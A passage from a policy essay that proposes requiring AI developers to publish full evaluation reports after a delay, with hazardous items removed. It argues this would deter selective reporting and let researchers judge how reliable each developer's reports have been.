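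There are too few qualified audit firms, so audits will probably be weak at first. This shortage does not justify relying on regulators alone, since they need the same scarce experts and usually pay them less.

#### Publication after a delay

Some secrets lose their commercial value quickly. A technique for getting better work out of a model, for example, may be common knowledge a year later. A law could require developers to publish the full account of a test after 12 months, or once they have withdrawn the model, with hazardous questions and answers still removed.

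This would come too late to affect the model's release. Its main value would be deterrence, because the biology developer would know that people would eventually learn about the 57%. Researchers could also check how reliable each developer's past reports had been and judge its new ones accordingly. The antidepressant case shows why the delay has to be short. Doctors had prescribed some of those drugs for two decades before anyone published the comparison.

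The duty to publish would have to fall on the developer, because the AI Office must delete the data it collects once it no longer needs it and so may have nothing left to release. Developers that have signed the Code must already keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years.
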